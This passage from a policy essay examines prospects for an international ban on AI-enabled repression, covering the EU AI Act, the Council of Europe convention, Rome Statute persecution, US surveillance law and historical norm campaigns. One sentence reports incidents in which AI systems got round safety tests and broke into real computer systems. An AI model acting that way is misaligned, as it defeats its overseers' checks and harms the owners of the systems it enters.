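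The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the surveillance bans unchanged. It added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Few people would defend either practice, yet the drafters still had to settle which body parts counted, how realistic an image must be and whether brightening an existing photograph was manipulation.

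They also addressed dual use, where one tool serves both accepted and forbidden purposes. A company may not sell an image generator meant for such pictures. It also may not sell a general-purpose one if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce them and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A similar rule for surveillance software could ban the sale of face-matching systems that have no safeguard against searches for protesters, without banning face matching itself.

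The largest exception depends on a system's purpose rather than the type of tool. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the provision, which excludes from the Act AI systems that serve only the military, defence or national security, whoever operates them. A private contractor working for an intelligence service is therefore also outside the Act. If an intelligence service uses a police system for national security purposes, the Act does not cover that use, though it still binds the police when they use the system themselves.

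EU member states have no common definition of national security. In 2020 the Court of Justice described it as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, including terrorism. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) observes that EU law defines public security, which the Act does cover, in very similar terms. A government that called a protest movement a threat to the constitutional order could therefore try to reclassify its surveillance as national security and so avoid the Act. It would still be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security, and the Court of Justice has held that EU rules still apply when a government obliges private companies to help. But these protections require judges to weigh privacy against security case by case, which a ban is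 supposed to make unnecessary.

Such weighing may be typical of the whole European approach. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that EU law uses the language of rights mainly to manage risk and keep institutions stable, and that other democracies shouldn't copy it on the assumption that it protects rights better. Their comparisons cover privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation, but not policing, and Article 5 is the part of the Act that looks least like risk management. Still, the exceptions for the police fit their description well, and a taboo on torture would not survive a similar exception that allowed it after a satisfactory impact assessment.

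### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also requires them to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but does not itself list any forbidden practices. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international human rights law.

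By June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026), including the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and Canada but not China or Russia. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification in October. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

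Even if the convention enters into force, it will do little to settle what a government may do at a protest. The Hungarian government, for example, could have replied that it had considered banning facial recognition and decided against it.

### Persecution as a crime against humanity

Amodei thinks large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should sometimes count as a crime against humanity. The closest existing crime is persecution. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines persecution as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity.

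A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused severely deprived one or more people of fundamental rights, in breach of international law. Surveillance interferes with privacy, but governments may lawfully limit privacy, and a judge might well hesitate to call the loss severe if nothing else happened to the victims. The accused must also have targeted the victims because they belonged to a group, on political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious, gender or similar grounds. An algorithm written to pick out Uyghurs would be strong evidence of this, but a system that flagged everyone who used too much electricity would be weaker evidence, even if most of those flagged were Uyghurs.

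Persecution must also be connected with another crime in the court's jurisdiction or another act on the statute's list of crimes against humanity, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment. This is probably the greatest obstacle to Amodei's idea, because surveillance isn't on the list. A government that watched a minority so closely that nobody dared to protest might not be committing persecution, because it would never have to imprison anyone.

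The acts must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population that follows from the policy of a state or organisation. A campaign of mass detention can qualify as an attack, even if no soldiers are involved. Finally, the accused must have known that their conduct was part of the attack. That would be easier to prove against the officials who ran the internment camps than against an engineer who worked on the face-matching software.

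China's repression in Xinjiang might meet all these requirements because of the camps. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups there may constitute crimes against humanity. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor had already declined to open an investigation in December 2020, because most of the alleged crimes took place in China, which hasn't joined the court. Members could add mass surveillance to the court's statute, but the amendment would bind only the members that accepted it.

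### What "lawful use" permits in the United States

A limit that seems simpler is to allow any lawful use, which avoids the need to define repression. This wording was at the centre of a 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But this limit forbids only what legislators and judges have already forbidden, and they made most of those rules when the police could follow only a few people at a time.

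Limits on collecting data can leave a large gap if agencies are free to buy similar data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But many phone apps collect similar information, and their makers sell it to brokers, from whom American agencies have bought it without a warrant. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data on sale. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, but the Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

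An agency could buy a list of the phones at a demonstration and see where each one was overnight, which usually reveals who owns it. This would not require facial recognition, so a ban on facial recognition would not prevent it.

Amodei's example is the recording of conversations in public places. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that it doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. A remark that any passer-by can hear on a street corner seems to fall outside that protection. If one such recording is lawful, a million might be too, and the law sets no obvious number at which they become a search.

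He may be too pessimistic about the courts. In *Carpenter* the Supreme Court protected a record of a person's movements, even though anyone could have seen many of them in the street, because the complete record reveals far more than a glimpse. In 2021 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against Baltimore's police, who had photographed the city from aeroplanes to trace people's movements. The same reasoning could protect a transcript of everything a person said in public. But the appeals court split eight to seven, and the Supreme Court said in *Carpenter* that it was not questioning ordinary security cameras or ruling on methods used for national security. Nobody can be sure how the courts would decide until a government builds such a system and somebody discovers it and sues.

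Congress could fill these gaps, as Amodei hopes, but it could also widen them, since a government with a majority can make a practice lawful. Hungary's parliament did this when it gave the police power to identify people at a banned march. Where the ruler controls both the legislature and the courts, a "lawful use" requirement hardly limits what the government can do.

### The case for vague wording

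One good reason to leave a ban somewhat vague is that more governments will sign it. Britain, where some police forces use live facial recognition, signed the Council of Europe convention but probably would not have signed a treaty that banned the practice. The signature at least gives campaigners a promise they can hold the government to.

Vague wording also makes evasion harder in some cases. The AI Act counts identification as "real-time" if it happens without significant delay. If the drafters had set a limit of one minute, the police could have set their software to wait 61 seconds. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the drafters worded the test so that a minor artificial delay would not get round the ban. The Act's definition of biometric data is also broad. It includes a person's voice and walk as well as their face, so it will cover some tools that hardly anyone uses yet.

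When a ban's terms are vague, people can't tell when someone has broken it. Kiefer reports in *AI Act in practice* that the Act contains many undefined legal terms, which the Commission had to supplement with guidelines. EDRi's lawyers thought that the Hungarian law plainly authorised real-time identification, while the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it depended on how the police used the software. A year after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. Vague terms are only one possible reason, since many national authorities share responsibility for enforcement.

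Schelling described how a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by finding "multiple definitions for all the terms". Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", a rule that would be easy to obscure in this way. Most democratic politicians could agree to it, partly because each could decide which resemblances to autocracies mattered.

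How vague a ban can be depends on who interprets it. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture without defining it, and its court has been able to tighten the standard over the decades. If a case about Hungary's law reached the EU's Court of Justice, the judges could decide what "real-time" means, and every member state would have to accept their answer. A worldwide norm against AI-enabled repression would have no such court, at least at first, so each government would interpret its own promise. This is a strong reason to start with a few narrow bans that need little interpretation, although precise bans carry their own risks once states begin to break the norm.

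## Campaigners, leading states and opponents

Even a narrow, well-drafted ban needs people to campaign for it. These campaigners, known as norm entrepreneurs, have to describe a familiar practice in a way that makes it look wrong, find an organisation to work from and win over the first governments. Finnemore and Sikkink call this kind of description framing, and stress that a new norm always competes with older ones. Suffrage campaigners faced a settled view of women's role. They chained themselves to fences and refused to pay taxes partly because such improper behaviour drew attention to their exclusion from politics. A campaign against AI surveillance competes with the belief that the police should use the best tools to catch criminals. Protesters in Hong Kong used a similar tactic to the suffragettes in August 2019, when they sawed down "smart" lampposts that they suspected were being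 used to spy on them.

The choice of organisation matters because staff bring their professional habits with them. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty norms whose costs and benefits they couldn't quantify. In the clean-up of the Mediterranean, by contrast, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Opponents of facial recognition had similar allies inside government in Europe's data protection authorities, which jointly called in June 2021 for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. The European Parliament voted for a ban on live biometric surveillance two years later.

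### Britain and the slave trade

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to end the British slave trade. They left slavery itself for later, because Parliament clearly had the power to regulate British ships, whereas freeing slaves in the colonies would have meant attacking the planters' property. Thomas Clarkson, one of the twelve, collected evidence from sailors in Bristol and Liverpool. Few British voters had ever seen a slave ship, so the committee circulated a diagram of one, the *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of people lying side by side in the hold. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade with about 390,000 signatures.

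Parliament still took another 15 years to abolish the slave trade. In 1806 the abolitionists won a law that stopped British traders from supplying foreign colonies, which they presented as a way to hurt France and its allies in wartime. In 1807 the House of Commons voted 283 to 16 to abolish the rest of the trade.

Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. It paid Spain £400,000 to sign a treaty in 1817 and pressed other governments to let the Royal Navy search their ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon ended its trade. The last regular route, to Cuba, closed in about 1867.

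In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8 per cent of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867, and some 5,000 British lives. For comparison, the United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on development aid, and most spend less. Naval spending is only a small part of the British figure, which also includes losses to planters and merchants and the higher price that British consumers paid for sugar. It therefore depends on assumptions about how the sugar trade would have developed without abolition. But even a much lower figure would be hard to reconcile with the realist view that great powers support only rules that suit them.

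Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's campaign against the slave trade to domestic religion and politics rather than concern for humanity as a whole. Many abolitionists were evangelicals or Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) who saw the trade as a national sin that corrupted their own society. They succeeded because British governments were often weak and needed their votes. Kaufmann and Pape call this exchange of political support a "saintly logroll". Persuading foreign governments mattered much less, since Britain could pay or threaten them.

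On this account, a norm against AI-enabled repression would need a minority, rather than a majority, of voters or legislators to care more about it than about most other issues, in a country where neither side can govern comfortably without that minority. The United States has something close to this in Congress, where libertarian Republicans and left-wing Democrats often vote together against surveillance. In April 2024 they proposed requiring officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages in a foreign-intelligence database, and the House of Representatives rejected the proposal on a tie, 212 to 212. But these legislators have not made their support for a government conditional on its surveillance policy, as the abolitionists sometimes did with the slave trade, and few of them want to spend money on stopping surveillance abroad.

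### The landmine ban

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They included Handicap International, which fitted artificial limbs, and the Mines Advisory Group, which cleared mines, so the campaign could speak from direct experience. By 1997 it had grown to more than 1,000 groups in about 60 countries, all demanding a ban on using, making, stockpiling and selling anti-personnel mines.

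The campaigners presented landmines, which armies regarded as ordinary weapons, as a humanitarian disaster. Mines explode under soldiers and children alike, and they remain dangerous long after a war. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and the campaign made heavy use of photographs of survivors. The Red Cross also challenged the military argument for mines with a 1996 study, which serving and retired officers endorsed. The study concluded that mines had rarely decided the outcome of a battle.

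Governments first tried to deal with mines through an existing weapons convention, whose members worked by consensus. Any of them could block a ban, and in May 1996 they agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa that October. At the end of it, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the first draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo under a South African chairman. Only governments that supported a ban could take full part, and they could outvote objectors with a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the other governments refused.

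By the usual count, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and Canada and two others also ratified it then. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" it that month, but they should have written "signed". The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force and received the fortieth in September 1998. Nine months was still very fast, but a signature mostly commits a government to seeking approval at home, so signatures can far outnumber ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, has 21 signatories and one ratification.

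*Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) argues that the landmine ban succeeded partly because the United States, Russia and China opposed it, and that the same was true of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Petrova attributes early adoption to states' desire to be leaders and to the praise campaigners gave them for it, whereas the usual account is that governments copy their peers and campaigners shame those that lag behind. The events of 1997 fit Petrova's account. Canada could hardly have made its name as the country that banned landmines if the United States had run the negotiations, and after the Americans withdrew from the Oslo talks, the others adopted a treaty with no exception for Korea.

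The moral standing of the early supporters also helped. Finnemore and Sikkink cite South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the ban influenced other African governments in particular.

A landmine ban could do much good without the great powers. Mozambique and Cambodia, two of the most heavily mined countries, both signed the treaty, and their people benefited from the clearance that followed, regardless of what Washington or Beijing did. A ban on domestic repression, however, protects people only if their own government accepts it. If China stays outside, the ban will not directly protect anyone in Xinjiang, no matter how many other countries join.

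### What the AI campaigns cover

The campaigns against facial recognition come closest to a campaign against AI-enabled repression. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using the technology, and more than a dozen others followed. In Europe, a coalition called Reclaim Your Face has campaigned since 2020 against biometric mass surveillance. Amnesty International launched its Ban the Scan campaign in New York in 2021 and later extended it to Hyderabad in India and to the occupied Palestinian territories. In June 2021, more than 170 organisations called for a worldwide ban on biometric surveillance in public places.

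Groups campaigning against facial recognition have a clear demand and a good way to frame it, since people cannot change their faces as they can a password. However, these groups are strongest where they can campaign freely. The landmine campaign could work inside the countries with the most mines, whose governments often welcomed its help, but anyone who tried to run Ban the Scan in Xinjiang would soon be imprisoned.

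The United Nations has also taken up the subject. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and asked governments to suspend live facial recognition in public until they had adequate safeguards. Two months later the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It says that governments and others should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is almost exactly the norm that Amodei wants, and China joined the consensus, but the recommendation is not binding and does not define "mass surveillance".

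In March 2023 the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than thirty mostly democratic governments, published principles for its members' own use of surveillance technology, including AI-driven video surveillance. This was close to Amodei's idea that democracies should restrain themselves first. The principles were voluntary, however. The United States chaired the coalition when it adopted them, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave.

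More recent initiatives have attracted much more attention, but hardly any of it concerns repression. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it to do. The text lists systematic human rights violations among the dangers, and the organisers give mass surveillance as one example of a possible red line, alongside others such as AI control of nuclear weapons. The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, which have not agreed on any with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

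Finland and Norway began the most prominent effort by governments. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. It responds to incidents in which AI systems got round safety tests and broke into real computer systems. The leaders want companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and help with verification. They say AI use should comply with international law, which includes human rights law, but they don't mention surveillance or repression.

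According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), 26 countries had joined the call for global AI oversight within four days, without the United States or China. On 28 October the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, met virtually with leaders from 29 countries. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, notes that the meeting came nine days after news that Finland, which has left the landmine treaty, planned to buy a million anti-personnel mines. Stubb had justified leaving by pointing to Russia, which never joined. Any government could use the same reasoning to leave an AI agreement that the leading AI powers had not joined.

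In November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers loss of control over AI and misuse such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The signatories promise to protect whistleblowers who report "systemic risks", which might help an engineer who discovers a surveillance programme, though nothing suggests that the drafters intended this.

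Later that month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed an AI safety summit in Barbados by warning that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they do so, the framework may come almost a year after the deadline in the red lines call. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) lists his priorities as independent evaluation of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents.

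At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a government can worry about losing control of AI because it wants that control for itself. Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes all four as "not free". They probably would not have signed a text condemning surveillance of their own citizens. The initiative might therefore lose members if it addressed repression, so its organisers have a good reason to leave the subject alone.

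### How many states have accepted a ban

To reach Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, a norm would need to be adopted by 65 of the 193 UN members. The clearest adopters are the 27 members of the European Union. The AI Act binds all of them to some ban on a repressive use of AI, such as social scoring, although Denmark's opt-out frees its police from parts of the Act. These countries make up 14 per cent of UN members, which leaves the norm 38 countries short of the threshold. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are due to take on the Act through their trade agreement with the EU, which would bring the total to 30. The Council of Europe convention adds none, because it doesn't forbid any particular practice. A few other countries have similar bans in their own laws, but they can repeal them without breaking an international commitment.

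Even 27 may be too high a count. The EU's members did not each decide separately, and one of them, Hungary, passed its law on identifying Pride marchers after the ban on live facial recognition had taken effect.

Counting governments that have only expressed support gives a very different answer. UNESCO had 193 members when they adopted its recommendation in 2021, so by that measure the norm had about three times as many supporters as it needed to pass the threshold, but no cascade followed. Finnemore and Sikkink also counted supporters when they put the landmine ban at 60 states in May 1997, but those governments were negotiating a treaty that would require them to destroy their stockpiles within four years. The UNESCO recommendation contained no commitment that definite. The threshold seems meaningful only when adopting the norm requires a government to give something up.

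### Which states are critical

China is the most obvious critical state. It governs about a sixth of the world's people, uses AI for repression more extensively than any other country and sells surveillance equipment abroad. A norm that China rejected might still restrain other states, but it would not cover the largest case of AI-enabled repression.

The United States is critical because American companies supply many of the chips and much of the software on which AI depends, and because other governments can point to American practice to excuse their own. But it has little enthusiasm for international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

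India matters because it is the most populous democracy and a heavy user of facial recognition. If it treated mass surveillance as normal policing, governments in Asia and Africa could reasonably say the norm was a European preference and had little to do with democracy. South Africa could again have the moral authority it had on landmines. Under apartheid, its pass laws used identity documents to control where Black people could live and work, so its government could speak from the country's experience of a state sorting its people by race. It has signed the Finnish and Norwegian call but has not led a campaign against surveillance.

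Petrova's argument offers some hope that middle-sized countries could start building the norm without the United States or China. Great-power opposition certainly exists, and Finland and Norway have shown that smaller countries want to lead on AI. So far they have sought control over frontier models, most of which American and Chinese companies build. A ban on identifying peaceful protesters would restrict their own police, so it is a less attractive way to gain prestige, though probably a more convincing one.

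### The case against a ban

China's main argument is that public order is a domestic matter. The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 applies this principle to AI, calling for respect for national sovereignty and opposing the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Many governments of former colonies find this argument persuasive, since powerful countries have often justified intervention on humanitarian grounds.

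China can also point to real violence. Attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014, and two months later a bombing at a market in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed dozens. The government says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. A state has a duty to protect people from such attacks, and outsiders who ask it to give up a means of doing so should be able to say what it could use instead.

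These arguments support some surveillance but not the system in Xinjiang. China has ratified the UN conventions against torture and racial discrimination, and so has accepted that some of what it does to its own people legitimately concerns other countries. The absence of attacks doesn't show that the cameras prevented them, because the authorities also interned a large part of the population. A narrow ban would still let the police look for known attackers.

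China has nevertheless won votes with its argument. In October 2022 Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council only to debate the UN's own report about Xinjiang. The council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The 19 included Kazakhstan and the Emirates, which later signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Some members probably agreed with China about sovereignty, while others depended on its trade or feared that the council might debate their own conduct next. Governments are unlikely to censure a state for abuses if they refuse even to debate a documented case.

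Democratic governments have their own objections. Live facial recognition helped London's Metropolitan Police make more than 1,000 arrests between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, including of people wanted for rape or violent assault. A campaign for a complete ban has to explain to victims of such crimes why the police should not have used the technology to find the suspects. Poorer countries may care more about obtaining AI than about restricting it. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants asked for shared computing power for countries that have little. Such countries would see a norm that mainly deprived them of affordable Chinese policing equipment as another barrier to obtaining AI.

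The suspicion that a ban serves American interests is harder to answer. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and for years it secretly collected the phone records of millions of its own citizens. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and a new law ended it in November 2015. When American officials or AI companies denounce Chinese surveillance, Beijing can claim, sometimes with some justification, that they are using moral arguments to gain an economic advantage.

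Britain faced the same suspicion over the slave trade. Foreign governments thought it wanted to ruin their colonies and use the right of search to control their shipping. France signed a treaty on searching ships in December 1841 but refused to ratify it the next year, after an outcry in its parliament. Britain's best answer was that it had abolished its own trade first, at great cost, but this took decades to have much effect, and Britain also had the world's strongest navy. Supporters of a ban on AI-enabled repression have no comparable means of forcing it on others, so they depend more on their credibility. A proposal from Washington that left American agencies free to buy location data would be easy to dismiss. One from countries such as Norway and South Africa, after they had accepted the same limits on their own police, would be much harder to portray as a weapon against China.

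## Shocking events and when they lead to a ban

Campaigners who cannot compel governments to act often hope a disaster will persuade them. Finnemore and Sikkink list wars and economic depressions among the events that make room for new norms, because people lose faith in the ideas they associate with defeat or failure. The ban on poison gas is an imperfect example, because although the main treaty followed the First World War, governments first banned gas in 1899, before any army had a gas shell.

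### Poison gas from 1899 to 1945

At a peace conference in The Hague, governments promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed largely because they didn't think the promise mattered. The American delegate, naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to join. He saw no logic in sparing men from gas when a navy could sink a ship at midnight and drown hundreds.

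The promise failed on 22 April 1915, when German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. They kept within the declaration's wording by using cylinders instead of shells, and they argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Other armies followed, and by the end of the war gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. Artillery killed far more, so the death toll cannot explain why governments singled out gas.

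Price and Tannenwald attribute much of the ban on gas weapons to the exaggerations of people who supported gas. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being disbanded in peacetime. Both groups spread wildly exaggerated accounts of what gas could do to a city. Opponents of gas repeated the same stories, so nobody corrected them until it was too late. Soldiers could actually protect themselves against gas better than against the other new offensive weapons.

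At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use anyway. The other delegates accepted it because it seemed to repeat what they had promised before and left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to either ban without the declaration of 1899. They argue that the declaration, although it had failed, made later promises easier because diplomats could say they were restoring an old rule. This can't be tested directly, but the diplomats did justify each ban by citing the one before.

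The protocol had weaknesses. It banned use but not possession, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind. The United States didn't ratify it until 1975. Italy ratified it but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, arguing that the Ethiopians were not a civilised nation. Many observers then expected gas to be routine in the next European war.

Yet the armies in Europe did not use gas against each other. Historians usually give three reasons, which Price and Tannenwald also list: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald think that abhorrence underlies the other two. In their view, armies were unready partly because the stigma had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. They also argue that fear of retaliation is not a sufficient explanation, since it did not stop either side from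 firebombing cities or sinking merchant ships. Their best evidence comes from the Pacific, where American forces could have used gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels but did not. Japan had used gas in China, but by 1945 it had little means of using it against the Americans.

One episode supports both sides of this argument. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military staff to consider drenching German cities with gas, and told them morality was beside the point. They advised against it, mainly because it would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Churchill gave up, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Deterrence was probably the main immediate reason gas was not used in Europe, while the norm explains why using it was treated as a separate step that needed a decision from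 the top.

The restraint covered only what armies did to each other. In the same years the SS murdered millions of Jews in gas chambers, and its victims had no army that could retaliate with gas. This is the most discouraging part of the record for a norm about how governments treat people under their control.

The stigma grew after the war. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price explains that people never got used to pictures of gassed civilians the way they got used to pictures of bombed ones. After a gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged. By then a shocking event could set off a response within weeks, because the rule it broke was already widely known.

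### Nuclear weapons after 1945

A catastrophe is not enough to create a taboo, since the nuclear taboo did not begin at Hiroshima. Price and Tannenwald show that contemporaries saw the atomic bombs as a continuation of the firebombing of Japanese cities, which had caused even more destruction in Tokyo. The heaviest conventional raids of the war came after the atomic bombs. In an August 1945 poll, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the decision to drop the bombs, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Tannenwald recounts that in 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, still predicted that nuclear weapons "would become accepted throughout the world".

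The stigma arose with the hydrogen bomb, and an accident did the most to spread it. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was far more powerful than planned, and radioactive ash fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of them died that September. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against the bomb, and parents worried about fallout even in countries that had never been at war. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground.

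Tannenwald describes how governments gradually restricted nuclear weapons through nuclear-free zones, arms control treaties and promises not to use them against states that had none. Each agreement created another forum in which a government would have to defend using the bomb. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. The taboo thus owes more to decades of political work than to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

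Several political scientists doubt that the public shares the nuclear taboo. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance. These respondents compared the odds of success, whereas people who hold a taboo should barely consider the forbidden option.

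In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a harder case, modelled on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, and the president can either invade or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Stanford News reports that 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians if an invasion might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

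In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans a similar scenario in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the scenario mentioned no military deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 per cent did. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8 to only 35.9 per cent, well below Sagan and Valentino's figure, probably in part because approving of a president's decision is easier than choosing the strike yourself. But more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to save just 100 soldiers.

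These experiments show that public opinion would be a weak restraint on a president in a costly war. They are weaker evidence about the taboo as a whole. Besides public opinion, Tannenwald's evidence for the taboo includes diplomatic statements, UN resolutions and leaders' private moral concerns, which a survey of the public can't measure. Respondents also answered alone, without hearing from generals, allies or clergy who opposed the strike. A researcher writing in Lawfare found that Americans and Indians were no less willing to support a nuclear strike when a partner country carried it out, which is a more worrying sign for anyone who hopes that states will censure their friends. None of the targets had nuclear weapons.

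Opposition to mass surveillance is unlikely to be firmer than opposition to nuclear war. If people will weigh two million foreign lives against the lives of 20,000 soldiers, many will also weigh their neighbours' privacy against the risk of another bombing. A shocking event can therefore weaken a norm as well as strengthen it, as the history of American wiretapping shows.

### Four surveillance scandals

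In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church, which found that three telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of millions of messages and that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters. It also found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

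Congress responded by creating permanent committees to oversee the agencies and, in 1978, by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act required officials to get approval from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The court and the committees still exist, but within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush allowed the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the court's approval. The *New York Times* exposed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress changed the law to permit much of it, with the court approving general procedures instead of individual targets.

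The Stasi's files came to light because the government that had kept them was collapsing. Crowds occupied the Stasi's Berlin headquarters in January 1990 and stopped officers from destroying more of the records. From 1992 Germans could read their own files, and many learned that a friend or spouse had informed on them. Employers used the files to dismiss teachers and officials who had been informers. Germans can still see their files, and the Stasi is still the standard example in German politics of what a state must not become. But no government had to give up anything as a result, because East Germany no longer existed and nobody proposed a treaty to bind other countries' secret police.

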